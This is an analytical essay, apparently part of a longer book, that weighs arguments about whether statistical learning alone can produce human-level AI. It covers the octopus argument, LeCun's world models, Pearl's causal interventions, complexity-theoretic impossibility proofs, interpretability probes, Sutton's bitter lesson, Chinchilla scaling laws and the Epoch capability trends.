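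The prediction about performance has held up badly. Bender and Koller expected that a system could not learn arithmetic from text alone, but Guerzhoy points out that language models have since learned to add integers. He concludes only that if there are barriers to learning about the world from passive data, nobody understands them well. Arithmetic is an easy case for the octopus, because almost everything to know about a number is how it relates to other numbers, and text can express those relations completely, whereas a stick also has a weight and a feel. Still, people who have never met a bear can give sensible advice about bears because they have read some, and the octopus would need only enough of the same relations (sticks are rigid, sharp points hurt, bears dislike noise) to give useful advice too.

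The octopus argument is therefore weak as a prediction about what systems can do. It may well be right as a claim about what understanding is, since no success at answering questions can refute it, but that claim has no bearing on human-level intelligence for anyone who judges by performance. Both versions apply only to a system that has nothing but text, which is the narrowest reading of "alone". A model that also learns from photographs has access to something besides words. A model can even learn a little from people's ratings about what a speaker wanted, which Bender and Koller say text leaves out.

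### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun thinks that a machine can learn what the octopus lacks, but only by observing the physical world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk he gave in Paris after leaving Meta to found the company AMI. He granted that language models pass exams and write good summaries, but said there was still no domestic robot and no car that could drive itself everywhere without a human as backup. He blamed the way language models represent the world, as text or as images cut into tokens and mixed with text.

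Su's essay held that learning algorithms already let machines perceive almost as people do, but that machines still could not think. LeCun argues nearly the opposite. He supports his view by comparing the text used to train a large model with the images a child sees, a comparison set out by the Vietnamese news outlet Kiến Thức. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, at roughly 3 bytes each. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

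Text: 20 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 6 × 10¹³ bytes, or 60 terabytes (TB)

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes = 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 TB

LeCun usually rounds both the text used to train a large language model and the visual data a child has taken in to about 100 TB, and calls the two amounts equal. He estimates that a person would need 400,000 years to read that much text.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In an earlier version from 2023, quoted in Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’*, LeCun had a two-year-old already ahead by a factor of 30.

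| | 2023 version | Recent version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child's age | 2 years | 4 years |
| Waking hours | 8,760 | 16,000 |
| Visual data per second | 20 MB | 2 MB |
| Total visual data | about 630 TB | about 115 TB |
| Text for a large model | 20 TB | 60 TB |
| Vision divided by text | about 30 | about 2 |

The estimate for the optic nerves fell to a tenth of its earlier value between the two versions, which reduced the child's lead far more than the growth in training text did. Neither ratio is very informative, because bytes measure the size of a recording, not how much anyone could learn from it. A television showing random static for four years would deliver just as many bytes. Real video is highly repetitive, and so is text, though probably to a different degree. LeCun counts the repetition in video as an advantage because seeing the same regularity in many forms helps a child find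 it. That is plausible, but it depends on the structure of the video, not on the number of terabytes.

People blind from birth are a harder case for the comparison, because they receive none of the 115 TB of visual data yet learn how objects fall, what containers do and what other people mean. LeCun could answer that they learn these things through touch and movement. If so, what matters is some contact with the physical world, and a fairly narrow channel is enough.

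LeCun's qualitative point is more convincing. People rarely write down what everyone knows from handling things, so text is probably a poor source for it. The shortage of capable robots fits this explanation. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he attributes the shortage to AI's limited intelligence, not to the machinery. The shortage also fits a rival explanation, that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on movement and very little time on algebra, so movement is the harder problem for any learner.

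### LeCun's alternative

LeCun's proposed remedy, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), addresses a difficulty with predicting video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a film. Engineers have therefore tried training systems to predict the brightness of each pixel directly. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, so that a pixel on either path is equally likely to be 1 (ball) or 0 (no ball). If the penalty is the squared error, guessing 1 or 0 gives an average penalty of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives 0.25. The system therefore learns to predict a grey smear in both places, even though the ball will appear in only one of them.

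A JEPA predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. During training, engineers hide part of a video. One network, the encoder, converts the visible part into a list of numbers that describes it in abstract terms, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second list from the first, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the prediction closer to the real list. If a bottle falls, the description can record that it will hit the floor and probably splash, and leave out the path of every droplet. The designers also have to keep the descriptions informative, because if the encoders produced the same list for every video, the predictor would always be right without having learned anything.

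LeCun says AMI's video models can already detect physically impossible events in video, according to The Next Web. This suggests they have learned some regularities of the physical world, though far less than a robot would need to clear a table. The case against predicting pixels has also become less decisive, because modern video generators produce sharp frames by choosing one plausible outcome instead of averaging them all. LeCun's complaint that such systems waste effort on unpredictable detail still applies.

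LeCun does not expect sight to be enough. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists persistent memory, reasoning and planning among AMI's aims, and reports that he gave no definite date for the company's first world model. He has also said that future systems will need emotions to set goals and grasp consequences. But JEPA trains networks on data by reducing a prediction error, so it is statistical learning by any ordinary definition. If LeCun is right, language models are insufficient on the narrowest reading of "alone", and perhaps on the next two, since feedback and practice on written problems add little knowledge of physical things. His argument would not show that statistical learning in general is insufficient. It also doesn't support the claim about human context, because a child can learn how bottles fall by watching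 them, without knowing what anyone wants.

### Seeing and doing

Observation has a limitation that more observation does not remove. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, distinguishes between observing that something is the case and making it the case. The two can require different predictions from the same data.

A greenhouse has a lamp and roof vents. In 1,000 hourly checks, the lamp was on with the vents open 450 times, off with the vents closed 450 times, on with the vents closed 50 times, and off with the vents open 50 times. Two different greenhouses could produce these counts. In one, a light sensor opens the vents when the lamp comes on and closes them when it goes off, but gets this wrong one time in ten. In the other, the lamp has no effect on the vents. Instead, a hidden timer that is on half the time controls both, and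 the vents fail to follow it one time in ten.

Now a gardener who wants fresh air switches on the lamp by hand, at a moment chosen at random.

| What the gardener does | Chance of open vents if the lamp controls them | Chance of open vents if the timer controls both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices that the lamp is lit | 90% | 90% |
| Switches the lamp on by hand | 90% | 50% |

Pearl writes the quantity in the top row as P(open | lit) and the quantity in the bottom row as P(open | do(lit)). A system that learns only from the log can estimate the first to any accuracy. Its best possible loss on the vents, given the lamp, is 0.325 in either greenhouse, so it cannot tell which greenhouse it is in by lowering its loss. More parameters or another million pages of the log won't help, but ten experiments probably would. If the gardener switches on the lamp ten times and the vents are open on nine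 of them, that result is about 40 times as likely in the first greenhouse as in the second.

The mathematics here is indisputable, but the premise that language models learn only from logs of this kind is doubtful. People constantly write about things they have done, such as clinical trials, repairs and recipes that went wrong. If a gardener writes that she turned on the lamp and nothing happened, she is reporting an intervention, and a model that reads her sentence learns something it could never have learned from the log. This doesn't make the model good at causal reasoning, but it means the argument no longer proves that it can't be.

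A system may even learn how to carry out interventions by reading about them. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate records of an expert, who ran experiments to find out which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could learn similar strategies from a few worked examples, especially when the examples included explanations. The experiments took place in small artificial worlds, and the agents had an expert to copy. Nobody has shown that a system would invent the idea of an experiment from text that contains none, but the text used to train language models does contain experiments.

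The causal argument is therefore sound for a pure text predictor in a new situation. It can repeat what others have found out about causes, but it cannot discover whether this particular lamp opens these particular vents. Adding ratings from people does not change that. Reinforcement learning does, because the system tries actions and observes the results. A harness that lets a finished model run code or operate equipment does too. If "alone" allows either of these, the objection becomes a practical question about how well systems choose their experiments. The research agents that failed to make progress on two unpublished papers suggest that systems still had much room to improve at this.

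### A proof that it would take too long

The arguments so far all concern missing information. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument that statistics cannot be enough. It argues that even a learner with perfect information would fail, because finding the right program would take an impossible amount of computation. If this argument worked, it would settle the whole question.

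"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and how people would behave in them. The paper also assumes that human cognition is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist. She only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

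Their standard for success looks very low. Write s for a situation, B for the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s for those that a person might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia's program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where the vertical bars count the members of a set and n is the length of the description of a situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and 5 would be human-like, random choice gets it right 5% of the time. The program has to do better than that by some margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows but not too quickly. Nor does Dr. Ingenia's method have to find such a program every time. A small but not negligible chance is enough.

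Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can do this for all cases in a reasonable time, meaning polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. When n is 50, a polynomial such as n³ is 125,000, while an exponential such as 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion.

The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of ones and zeros, each labeled 0 or 1. It is promised that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and it must decide which is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

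Suppose Dr. Ingenia did have a fast method. We could give it the strings from Perfect-vs-Chance as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test each resulting program on fresh examples. If the best program beat chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. With enough runs and tests, our answer would nearly always be correct. The whole procedure would also be fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

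Van Rooij and colleagues draw very strong conclusions from this. They call near-future AI systems "decoys" that can impress people but will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and they think careful testing will always expose them. They also reject the idea of building human abilities one at a time, because fitting the pieces together would amount to solving the whole problem quickly. The argument seems to apply to Su's apprentice too, since its conversations with users would be more samples of human behaviour.

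Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof uses the same letter for two different kinds of data. Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance do not come from people and can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail on those examples, and then the proof's contradiction would not arise. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

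Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to a different task. Nothing in it depends on human cognition, so it could equally be used to "prove" that sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, is intractable, although neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to declaring a particular logic puzzle hopeless because some puzzles of its type are.

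Human behaviour has a lot of structure that could make it easier to learn. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs because their design suits the way images are organised. In a presentation reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language studies, van Rooij described the theorem more cautiously, as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every method in use makes such assumptions.

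Guerzhoy finds one possible defence of this argument incomplete. The defence is that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include the hard patterns somewhere. But the pattern may become much easier to learn if the training data include the written working, and the task becomes artificial if they don't. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but failing at that hardly makes a machine less intelligent than a human.

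Language models also provide some practical evidence, because predicting the next token is a way of learning human behaviour from examples, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the response. The models do this far better than blind guessing from the whole vocabulary would. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that their theorem concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one level of complexity cannot refute it. But a theorem about worst-case growth also cannot show that systems will fail at the level of complexity found in human life.

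The argument is meant to cover every reading of "alone", since Dr. Ingenia may use any method, and in that respect it is the strongest of those considered here. But it does not establish the insufficiency claim on any of those readings until someone shows that human behaviour is among the patterns that are hard to learn. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown that human behaviour is easy enough to learn, either.

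### Fitting a curve or building a model

The remaining argument underlies the phrase "just statistics". Adnan Darwiche, an AI researcher, made it carefully in the late 2010s. He distinguished a model-based approach, in which a system represents knowledge about the world and reasons with it, from a function-based approach, in which engineers fit a function that maps inputs directly to outputs. A student who draws a line through measurements of pressure and volume is fitting a function. Training a neural network does the same with vastly more inputs and a far more complicated curve.

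Darwiche argues that a fitted function fails in new circumstances because it leaves out the mechanism. Suppose a function predicts when an alarm will sound, and fire is one of its inputs. It may predict very well without representing whether heat or smoke sets off the alarm. If a guest lights a cigarette in the living room, a person who knows that the alarm detects smoke can predict that it will sound, even if no one has smoked there before. To make the same prediction, the function would have needed training examples that included smokers.

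He concluded that neural networks had succeeded because certain tasks, such as recognising objects, are simpler than researchers had supposed, simple enough for a function of manageable size. He wrote that these tasks barely rise to the level of what many animals can do. He left open how many other abilities were equally simple, and he wanted researchers to combine functions with models. The comparison with animals is less convincing now, given what language models have since achieved in mathematics. His distinction between functions and models has also become less sharp, because a system that writes out its working and then reads it back applies its function repeatedly, which looks much more like reasoning than a single step from input to output does.

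Darwiche's question is still open, though. A network could fit its curve by memorising many shortcuts or by building an internal model of whatever produced the data. Researchers can now look inside networks to find out which.

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello-GPT, a small network they trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, without the rules, a picture of the board or a record of whose pieces were where. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, which correctly read the state of nearly every square from the network's internal activity. A probe might find a pattern that the network never uses, so they also altered the internal activity to match a slightly different board. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was evidently using its internal representation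 of the board.

Later work on the same network challenges Su's premise that systems cannot create their own categories. The original researchers had looked for black and white pieces, and found that only a fairly complicated probe could read them. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a very simple probe worked if they looked instead for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. The network had learned a category that its developers had neither supplied nor expected. Su could still object that the network doesn't understand why people play Othello, but that objection is about human context and doesn't show that the network merely sorts things into categories made by others.

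Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so it may make the method look better than it is. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something comparable in Llama 2, a family of general language models. Simple probes could recover approximate latitudes and longitudes from the models' internal activity as they processed place names, and could recover dates for historical figures and works of art. Text prediction had evidently given the models something like a rough map and a timeline. This is weaker evidence than the Othello experiment, because a model may not always rely on the map a probe finds when it answers questions about geography.

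Keyon Vafa and colleagues obtained a much less favorable result in 2025, using a test similar to Guerzhoy's story about the astronomers. They trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. If the network had learned the mechanism behind the orbits, it should have been easy to adapt to predicting the force on each planet. They trained it a little further on forces and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Several general-purpose language models also failed to apply the law when given some of the forces as examples, though their training data surely included many descriptions of it.

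This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct model of the mechanism. Vafa and colleagues also re-examined networks trained on Othello, and found that they tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. The two Othello results are compatible because training can produce real internal structure, but only as much as helps with the prediction task. Kepler's work on the planets may be another example. He described their orbits accurately without a law of gravitation, which Newton supplied later.

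The curve-fitting argument has some force against any system that learns by prediction alone, and human ratings of its answers would not fix the problem. The argument has less force when training rewards a system for coping with changed conditions, because shortcuts then lower its score. An agent with tools could also fit explicit formulas to the orbits, as Vafa and colleagues did, until one worked in every solar system.

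## Compute, scaling laws and the bitter lesson

Critics of statistical learning mostly point to something a learner cannot get from data. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, points instead to something researchers keep putting in and would do better to leave out. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation have won by a large margin. His argument has three premises:

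1. Compute gets exponentially cheaper. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available.
2. Two general methods can use almost any amount of it. One is search, which means trying out many possibilities and comparing the results. The other is learning.
3. Building human knowledge of a field into a system helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge then holds back further progress.

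The third premise is partly about researchers. Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but thinks they do in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other and become attached to their own approach, and because hand-made additions complicate a system until it can no longer make good use of more compute.

He supports this with four cases. The last column of the table adds what people still had to provide, which he says little about.

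| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it | What people still provided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Knowledge of the game's special structure | Deep search on special hardware, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | The rules and much of the method for scoring positions |
| Go | Knowledge of the game, meant to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play, some 20 years later | The rules and, at first, records of human games |
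| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, later neural networks | Transcribed recordings |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and other hand-chosen features | Deep neural networks | Labelled photographs and part of the network's design |

Sutton's history is accurate, but he chose cases that support his argument. None of the four fields requires a system to work out what somebody wants, and in all of them a computer can easily score an attempt, since a game has a winner and a recording has a correct transcript.

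People often take more from the essay than this history can support. The four cases support well the claim that methods able to use growing compute have beaten hand-built knowledge. They count somewhat against the stronger claim that today's methods will reach human-level intelligence once someone runs them on enough chips, because more compute helped only after someone had found a method that could use it. Faster processors alone would not have let the chess program of 1997 master Go, which has far too many possible moves. Programs first had to learn to judge positions. Sutton calls for agents that can discover things as people do, without claiming that anyone has built them, and in 2025 he doubted whether language models, which depend on human writing, follow his lesson at all.

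Even the weak reading only partly conflicts with Su's essay. Sutton's warning applies to writing rules for what customers usually mean, but not to letting the system ask them, because each customer's answer is new information that extra computation cannot replace.

### Brooks's reply

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the human ingenuity Sutton believes he has removed has only moved elsewhere. Seven years later, we can check most of Brooks's objections.

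Brooks's best example is the convolutional network, which made modern image recognition work. Its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they made the network slide the same small filter across the whole image. A three-by-three-pixel filter has nine adjustable numbers. If every pixel of a 100 by 100 image were instead connected separately to each of 10,000 outputs, the layer would have 100 million. Brooks thinks it would be absurdly expensive to make a network learn what its designers already know. Sutton grants that vision networks use convolution, but does not treat it as a problem for his argument.

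In 2020, researchers at Google tested something close to this with the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has to learn most of how they relate. When they trained it on about a million images, it did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks. With hundreds of millions of images, it did as well or better. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge made up for limited data, but lost its advantage as data became plentiful. This is roughly the pattern Sutton describes, except that convolution never became a hindrance, and many engineers still use it. One commenter on Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge might last if it excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones.

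Brooks also objected that most problems need a network designed specifically for them. This looks much less plausible now that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, handles text, images and sound. His point about training data is stronger. He describes a network that classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, because it had never been taught that stop signs are red. He argues that engineers who fix this by creating a huge labelled dataset are building in knowledge, just as if they had programmed it. Pre-training a language model doesn't require those labels, but it still depends on what people have written.

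On cost, Brooks warned that Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, was slowing down and that learning everything from data was becoming too expensive for universities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. Over the seven years since Sutton's and Brooks's essays, those rates compound to about a 17-fold increase in compute per dollar and a 610-fold increase in spending. Sutton gave falling prices as the ultimate reason for his lesson, but companies' increased spending has contributed far more to the recent growth in compute. The approach has become extraordinarily expensive, as Brooks predicted, but his prediction that this would make it impractical has so far been wrong.

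He expected specialised chips to make matters worse by tying engineers to particular network designs. This has been less of a problem than he feared because one architecture has spread so widely, although that may also make it harder for a very different architecture to compete. His complaint about power also remains fair, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and the computers in a 2019 self-driving car needed about 2,500.

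Brooks concludes that we should count everything a solution requires, and that every success so far has needed a great deal of human ingenuity. This is compatible with the weak reading of Sutton but is a good reason to reject the strong one.

### Measuring what compute buys

Sutton does not say how much a given amount of compute will improve a system. A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported measurements for language models. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. The loss followed a power law. With plenty of data, each doubling of the number of parameters reduced the loss by the same percentage, about 5%. Each doubling also required twice as many extra parameters as the one before, so returns diminished from the start. The shape of the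 network mattered little, since the ratio of its width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and training text should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. Kaplan's team had overestimated the value of size because they used one training schedule for runs of every length and relied mostly on very small models.

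DeepMind tested the advice with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Since compute was nearly constant, the improvement came from dividing it better between model size and training data, even though people usually cite scaling laws as evidence for the importance of compute.

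Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their measurements in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the words so far never fully determine the next one.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training.
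- A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results, as they do for E.

Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

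We can use the constants published in 2022 (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) to calculate the loss for a model of Chinchilla's size and for one trained with ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and text.

| | Chinchilla's size | Ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
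| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ideal predictor's loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but that total includes E, which no model can remove. The part that training can remove falls by about 29%.

The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published chart. They noticed that the 2022 paper's error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the exponents had also made the published formula less accurate. The corrected constants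 (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) give losses of 1.97 and 1.92 for the same two models.

These totals are close to the old ones, but the two versions give different estimates of how much further the loss can fall. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the ideal predictor's in the first version and only 0.16 above it in the second. That difference is a concern for anyone using the formula to estimate how far pre-training can go.

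The formula is more reliable for deciding how to split a training budget between model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to increase both together holds up well, and Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers still deliberately depart from this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it minimises loss for a fixed training budget, but a company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, which is cheaper to run.

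The formula does worse as a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the formula could predict the losses of large runs from those of small ones, and found that its errors grew with the gap in compute. There is also no accepted theory to support such forecasts. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law.

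### From loss to ability

The loss is an average per token, so the effect of a small fall from 1.94 to 1.86 compounds over a passage. The larger model in the table would typically give a 100-token passage about 1,300 times the probability that the smaller one gives it.

Average loss can also hide a large improvement on a few important tokens. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains ten that depend on following an argument, and a model raises its probability for the right token at each of them from 10% to 90%. Its average loss on the page falls by only 0.022. Small differences in accuracy per step can also become large differences over a long task. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error about 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will do so about 61% of the time. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that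 smooth changes in loss could hide qualitative changes, much as an economy's growth rate does not show which technologies are behind it.

A small fall in loss can therefore accompany a large gain in ability, but it need not, since a model could lower its average loss by getting better at predicting web-page boilerplate. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would keep producing better performance on useful tasks. It mostly has, but that is a separate observation that does not follow from the formula.

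No value of L corresponds to human-level intelligence either. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. If loss were the test of human-level intelligence, language models would have passed it years ago. The formula also describes only pre-training, so it cannot predict what reinforcement learning or a better harness will add.

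The term E, the loss that more parameters and more training cannot remove, bears on the human-context claim. It is the lowest loss possible for a predictor that sees only the preceding text. If a woman begins a message to her sister with "I'm going to be", nobody can confidently predict "late" from those words alone, but a friend who knows that her train was cancelled can. A text predictor's uncertainty about that word is part of E because the text doesn't mention the train. This gives Su's complaint a precise form, although the predictor could get the missing information just as well from a calendar or a news feed as from a conversation.

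### Forecasts of a plateau

Kaplan and colleagues, who made scaling laws famous, also made one of the first forecasts of a limit to scaling. Two of their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. They guessed that transformers might reach their best possible performance there, having extracted all the reliable information in text, though they thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla came close to that amount of compute two years later, and the largest training runs have since gone well beyond it. The contradiction arose because Kaplan's team expected training text to grow slowly as compute increased, and it disappeared once developers followed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to use more text.

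Gary Marcus published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index of AI capability for a record length of time. In late 2024 several news organisations reported that larger pre-training runs were producing disappointing gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to promote scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

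The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best single record of what happened next. It combines results from many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and then how capable each model must be to get its scores. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the scale is arbitrary. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models is meaningful. Earlier scores can also move by a few points when Epoch updates the calculation.

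According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored 136.6 in September 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. Given this rise of about 30 points in two years, it is hard to argue that progress stalled.

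The reports of late 2024 were partly right. A later analysis by Epoch AI found that the overall frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, but that models without this reasoning training had advanced by only 6. Developers had put their best efforts into reasoning models, so the lower figure probably understates what pre-training alone could have achieved. Even so, it suggests that ordinary pre-training was yielding smaller gains, and that progress continued because developers found another method that could use large amounts of compute. This is good evidence for the weak reading of the bitter lesson but poor evidence for the strong one, since scaling up pre-training alone would apparently have produced slower progress.

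The index is also limited as evidence about general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores correlate well even across different fields, which makes a single number more reasonable than it might seem. But this correlation doesn't cover abilities that few benchmarks test. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a benchmark built around a complex board game to test whether systems improve through their own attempts, and the early results suggested that they struggle to. A system can therefore rise quickly on the index and still be weak at learning from its own attempts, which any new employee has to do.

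Su said in 2017 that the future did not lie in more powerful processors and algorithms, a forecast that has held up about as badly as Marcus's forecast of a wall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 use about 260,000 times as much compute as those of 2017. Su may still be right about what will matter from now on, but that growth did a good deal to make possible the fluent conversation his apprentice needs.

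### What the sceptics now claim

Many experts doubt that scaling will be enough. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. It's less clear what they were rejecting, since "current approaches" could mean larger language models of the kind available at the time, or also reinforcement learning and everything else that developers have scaled since. Most respondents worked in universities, where they had little chance to try the largest models in development but also less reason to promote them. The survey also came before most of the progress described above.

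In late 2025 Sutskever described the years from 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with much larger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought the central problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also said he expects that a major new architecture remains to be found. Both men run companies that buy enormous amounts of compute, and neither proposes doing without it. Like LeCun's remarks, theirs give only limited support to the claim that statistical learning alone is insufficient, since a new architecture would presumably still learn from data.

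Marcus has long argued for a different remedy, combining neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. His prediction that deep learning would hit a wall was wrong, but some of his complaints about reliability still hold. More than three years after his article, GPT-5 scored zero on avoiding made-up facts in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The claim that scaling has stopped working is different from the claim that it will not suffice for human-level intelligence. If scaling had stopped working, more compute would no longer bring more ability, and the record to autumn 2026 contradicts this. But scaling could still be insufficient even if every point on Epoch's chart is correct, because the line could keep rising without reaching human level, or it may be measuring the wrong thing. We can test this second claim by looking for abilities that stay flat while everything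 else improves. Memory storage, where both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, is a good candidate. However, one change of method could quickly fix such an ability, as reasoning training did for mathematics, so a lack of progress is much weaker evidence against future methods than against present ones.

A third possibility is that scaling keeps working but becomes too expensive to continue. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the likely obstacles to scaling through 2030, including power and data, and judged that developers could probably overcome each of them. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind are less sure. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but might equally reach the natural limits of present methods by then.

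Their estimates allow a rough calculation of how much progress would slow if spending merely stopped growing. Each year, by these estimates, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3, better hardware by 1.5 and growing investment by 2.5, or about 11 in total. Without growth in investment, the total would be 4.5. If ability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, as the steady climb of the index loosely suggests, the progress that now takes a year would take about 19 months. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms.

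## Human knowledge in training, and learning from experience

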